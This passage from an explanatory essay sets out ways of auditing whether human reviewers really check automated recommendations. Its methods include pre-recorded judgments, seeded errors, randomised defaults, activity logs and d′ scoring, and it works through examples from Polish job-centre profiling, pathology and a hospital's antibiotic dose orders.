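Clerks could also influence the result by choosing how to enter the answers, so the 0.58% does not show that the computer decided nearly every case. The list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness, so one clerk would tick "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills, depending on what the clerk thought the real problem was. A different tick could produce a different profile without any override. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and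 that some worked around it without openly correcting it.

AlgorithmWatch adds that practice varied between offices. In many, the computer's result was final, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment, so a national average combines both kinds of office.

The length of the interviews is better evidence of poor review. In 2015, 69% of them took four minutes or less, or at most 15 seconds for each question the clerk had to answer. Together with the correction rate, this shows that clerks rarely corrected the computer openly and that many had little chance to do it well. These figures don't show how often clerks agreed with the computer. The government withdrew the system after a ruling by Poland's Constitutional Tribunal. The ruling was based on procedure and data protection, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) explain in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, so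 nobody had to settle that question.

### Recording a judgment before the aid's answer

An auditor can see whether an aid changed someone's mind by recording what they thought beforehand. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with an AI's estimates on the screen. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%.

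In 67 of the 560 aided judgments, the expert's answer moved across the 25% line to agree with the AI. In 29 of these, the AI was right and the expert corrected a mistake. In the other 38, or 7% of all aided judgments, the expert had been right and switched to the AI's wrong answer. Counting overrides would have missed all 38, because the final record shows only that the expert agreed with the AI.

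The difference between 38 and 29 could easily be chance. Still, it is striking that the AI did not help more at the threshold, since it cut the average error of the estimates overall from about 14.4 percentage points to 12. An auditor who scored only the estimates would have called the AI a success and missed what was happening to the decision they were for.

The 7% is a share of all 560 judgments, but the error was possible only when the AI was wrong and the expert was initially right. The figure is therefore easy to misread as the chance that an expert gives in to a wrong AI. If, for illustration, 90 of the judgments met both conditions, experts would have given in 42% of the time in those cases. An audit should report both figures.

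Some of the 38 switches might have happened without the AI, because a pathologist who estimates 27% one day may well estimate 23% two weeks later. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that judged the images twice without the AI. Such a group would have shown how many switches to expect from rereading alone.

A hospital could reduce this noise by asking for the clinician's dose a few seconds before showing the software's. But the results may not apply to clinicians who normally see the software's dose before choosing their own. The method also misses errors that the clinician and the software share, for instance when both rely on last week's kidney result. Its main drawback is the time a second decision takes, which the hospital can limit by sampling perhaps one order in 20.

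### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a selection an auditor knows is wrong and inserts, without real consequences, to see whether the reviewer catches it. US airport security has used seeded errors for years. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes software that displays fictional guns and explosives on X-ray images of real baggage. The dangerous commands planted among Claude Code's permission prompts were also seeded errors.

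An auditor who plants errors knows how many there are, and so can measure the catch rate directly. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend planting errors of a specified kind in cases that experts have otherwise verified, and scoring false alarms as well as misses. If only misses were scored, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. A reviewer may also spot a wrong dose and replace it with another wrong one, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that tests of oversight measure the quality of the intervention as well as detection.

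A fair test needs an error that the reviewer could have found. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI models that check recommendations and always showed them the evidence against each planted error, so missing information could not explain a failure. For the antibiotic, this means planting a 500 mg dose only where the clinician has access to the kidney result that rules it out.

Seeding can't detect kinds of error that the auditor didn't think to plant. It is also the hardest of these methods to run safely, because every time a clinician signs a seeded order, the software has to cancel it immediately and substitute the right dose. Results can also go missing. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, GAO found that incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading had left gaps in the airports' records of their X-ray tests.

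### Varying the recommendation at random

If two options are both acceptable, an auditor can randomly choose which one the aid favours, as in the trial of the farming analysts. Suppose a hospital's guideline accepts either 250 mg or 500 mg for some patients, and the software preselects each dose for 100 of them. If clinicians order 500 mg for 90 patients when it is the default and for 40 when it isn't, the default has raised the share of 500 mg orders by 50 percentage points (95% interval about 39 to 61).

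Randomly varying which of two acceptable doses appears as the default shows the aid's influence even when nobody can say which dose is right. Recording a clinician's judgment beforehand also shows this, but requires the clinician to decide twice. A large shift toward the default isn't necessarily bad. A clinician who thinks the two doses equally good loses nothing by taking the one on the screen, and might still catch a dangerous dose. The method can't test that, because it would be wrong to expose patients to a dangerous dose at random. Even with two acceptable doses, the hospital needs ethical approval and has to accept some inconsistency in treatment during the test.

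### Time spent and evidence opened

Most software already logs how long a case was on the screen and which tabs the reviewer opened. These logs are useful for showing that a case was not properly reviewed. If a competent clinician needs 40 seconds to check a dose and the median order takes six seconds, most orders are going through unchecked.

Logs are much worse at showing that a review took place. Most of the students misled in the space-capsule experiment had opened all the evidence they needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. A log would probably have shown them working hard, and they were confident, but they missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

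Logs cost little, but staff may see them as surveillance. Staff who know that managers count opened tabs can open the tabs without reading them.

### Comparing aided with unaided decisions

Recording reviewers' judgments before they see the aid's answer gives some idea of how well they do alone, but they may not try as hard if they know the answer is about to appear. For a fuller comparison, a hospital can have clinicians judge similar past cases with and without the software, so that no current patient goes without useful help.

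Gan and Gan suggest scoring both tests with a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who rejects 3% of cases at random has a d′ of zero, even if the override rate looks acceptable.

The measure also shows whether people and software perform better together than either does alone. Under Gan and Gan's assumptions, the squared d′ values of independent sources add up. Suppose pharmacists checking for wrong orders have a d′ of 1.5 on their own, and a program that gives each order a risk score has a d′ of 2. Pharmacists who make full use of the program should reach 2.5, since 1.5² + 2² = 2.5². If they reach only 2, they do no better than the program alone. Either their evidence overlaps with the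 program's or they are deferring to it, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Repeated unaided tests can also reveal a loss of skill. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy in several hospitals. Doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterwards. Lost skill is one possible explanation, but the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

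These tests take experts away from their work, and people may try harder in a test than they usually do. The tests measure how well reviewers can perform, which can be much better than how they perform when they can see the software's answer and patients are waiting.

### An audit of the antibiotic orders

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether clinicians' review of preselected doses is worthwhile. It has checked a random sample of the software's doses and found 97% right. Over several weeks it plants 60 wrong doses among the real orders, and clinicians catch 12, or 20%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 32%.

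Specialists also confirm that 600 ordinary doses were right, and clinicians changed 12 of them. This gives a false override rate of 2%, with an interval of about 1.2% to 3.5%.

Under the earlier formula for the value of review, the clinicians would remove 6 of the 30 errors in every 1,000 orders and add about 19 new ones. The table also shows the results with both rates at the favourable or unfavourable ends of their intervals. The last row counts one missed error as equal to ten false overrides.

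| Per 1,000 orders | No review | Best estimate | Favourable ends | Unfavourable ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 30 | 43 | 32 | 60 |
| Total harm | 300 | 259 | 216 | 298 |

If the two kinds of error do equal harm, the hospital should drop the review, because it adds errors even on the favourable figures. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as the other kind, review reduces harm by about 14% on the best estimate and by almost nothing on the unfavourable figures. That is a reason to keep some review, but four out of five wrong doses still reach the pharmacy, so the hospital should change how clinicians review doses.

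Three quarters of the reviewers' changes are mistakes, but a manager could not tell this from their override rate. They change about 25 orders in 1,000, or 2.5%, which is so close to the software's 3% error rate that their review might look nearly perfect.

Asking clinicians to be stricter probably wouldn't help. With their current ability to tell right doses from wrong ones (d′ = 1.2), they could catch half of the errors, but they would also wrongly change about 11% of the correct doses, and the total harm would still be about 260. If the form showed that morning's kidney result beside the dose, and this let them catch half of the errors while still wrongly changing only 2% of the correct doses, the total harm would fall to about 169.

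The hospital would then need a second audit to see whether the new form worked, and 60 seeded errors may be too few. If the true catch rate doubled to 40%, comparing two audits of that size would detect the change only about two times in three. With about 80 seeded errors in each audit, the comparison would detect it four times in five. The intervals are also accurate only if the results are independent. If six clinicians each saw ten of the errors, one very good or very bad reviewer could change the total a lot, and the true uncertainty would be greater than the intervals show.

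### Objections to seeding

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, for example if a planted dose is always a round number or always appears on a Monday. The auditor can ask reviewers afterwards which cases they thought were tests, and check whether they guess better than chance. Using a second method also helps. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport screening, projects images onto X-rays and also sends role players through checkpoints with prohibited items.

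Telling staff that tests take place will probably make them more careful, so the catch rate will overstate how carefully they worked before. This matters less if the tests are permanent, because the extra care becomes part of the routine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends exposing reviewers to seeded faults partly for this reason.

A harder problem is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers might miss different errors, but the result shows how much a catch rate can depend on the mix of errors. Litvak doesn't know how this mix compares with the errors in real papers.

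A hospital that tests its staff by planting only excessive doses would not learn whether they notice missing interaction warnings. It can base the planted errors on mistakes the software has made and report the results for each kind separately. It can also compare these results with real errors that pharmacists find later, though that comparison will leave out errors nobody finds.

Some staff will feel that their employer is trying to trap them, which is reasonable if one missed test can damage a career. Judging someone on so few tests is also poor measurement. In an earlier report, GAO warned that covert test results can't serve as a comprehensive measure of an individual screener's performance. A clinician who caught one of three seeded errors might have a true catch rate of 10% or 80%. The results are better suited to judging the form, the workload and the software.

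Professionals accept testing when the rules are open. Gan and Gan note that licensed operators of American nuclear reactors take an operating test every year and practise abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. A hospital could tell clinicians in advance that it will seed errors, show them each one they miss straight away, and keep the results out of appraisals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that training should include cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and that overriding it should not harm anyone's career.

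### What overseers ask for

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people who had just overseen an AI what would have helped. Twelve experienced graders, in four groups, had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Most started to regrade every answer, then realised they couldn't finish. Some felt useless or bored, and one felt guilty about lowering students' marks.

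The graders wanted to understand their own role and the AI's strengths and weaknesses. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful, such as passing a student whom the AI had wrongly failed, and to talk to other graders. Some wanted to discuss the marks with the AI, and one group made it a dancing penguin. The researchers caution that a human-like AI might increase bias.

Two groups removed the "accept" button for individual answers, because it drew them back into grading every one. This is sensible for someone who can check only a sample, but an auditor then can't tell from the records whether a grader checked an unchanged answer or nobody opened it. The software could log which answers the grader opened, without asking for a verdict on each.

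The study is small, and it records what people wanted without testing whether having it would help them catch errors. One idea from the study, showing overseers how many AI errors they have found, fits well with seeding. Reviewers seldom learn what they missed, and seeded errors are among the few cases where the software can show them immediately.

### Signs that call for redesign

No single threshold separates good review from bad. The table lists patterns that should prompt a change, each with a likely cause and a first thing to try.

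| Sign | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Staff override far less often than the aid is wrong | Overriding takes more effort or carries more risk than agreeing | Ask for a reason for a sample of agreements too, or for neither |
| Reviews are shorter than a competent check | Too many cases for each reviewer | Send people only the risky cases |
| Staff open the evidence but miss seeded errors | They don't know what would reveal a mistake | Show the evidence that separates right from wrong, and train on known-wrong cases |
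| Staff adjust the inputs to get the result they want | The form lacks an option, or they fear a formal override | Add the option and make overriding safe |
| Unaided catch rates fall from year to year | Staff are losing practice | Schedule regular work without the aid |

If the catch rate stays low after such changes, the organisation should stop counting the signature as a safeguard. It then has to either justify the aid as an automatic system or stop the aid from selecting and give the decision back to someone with the time and information to make it.
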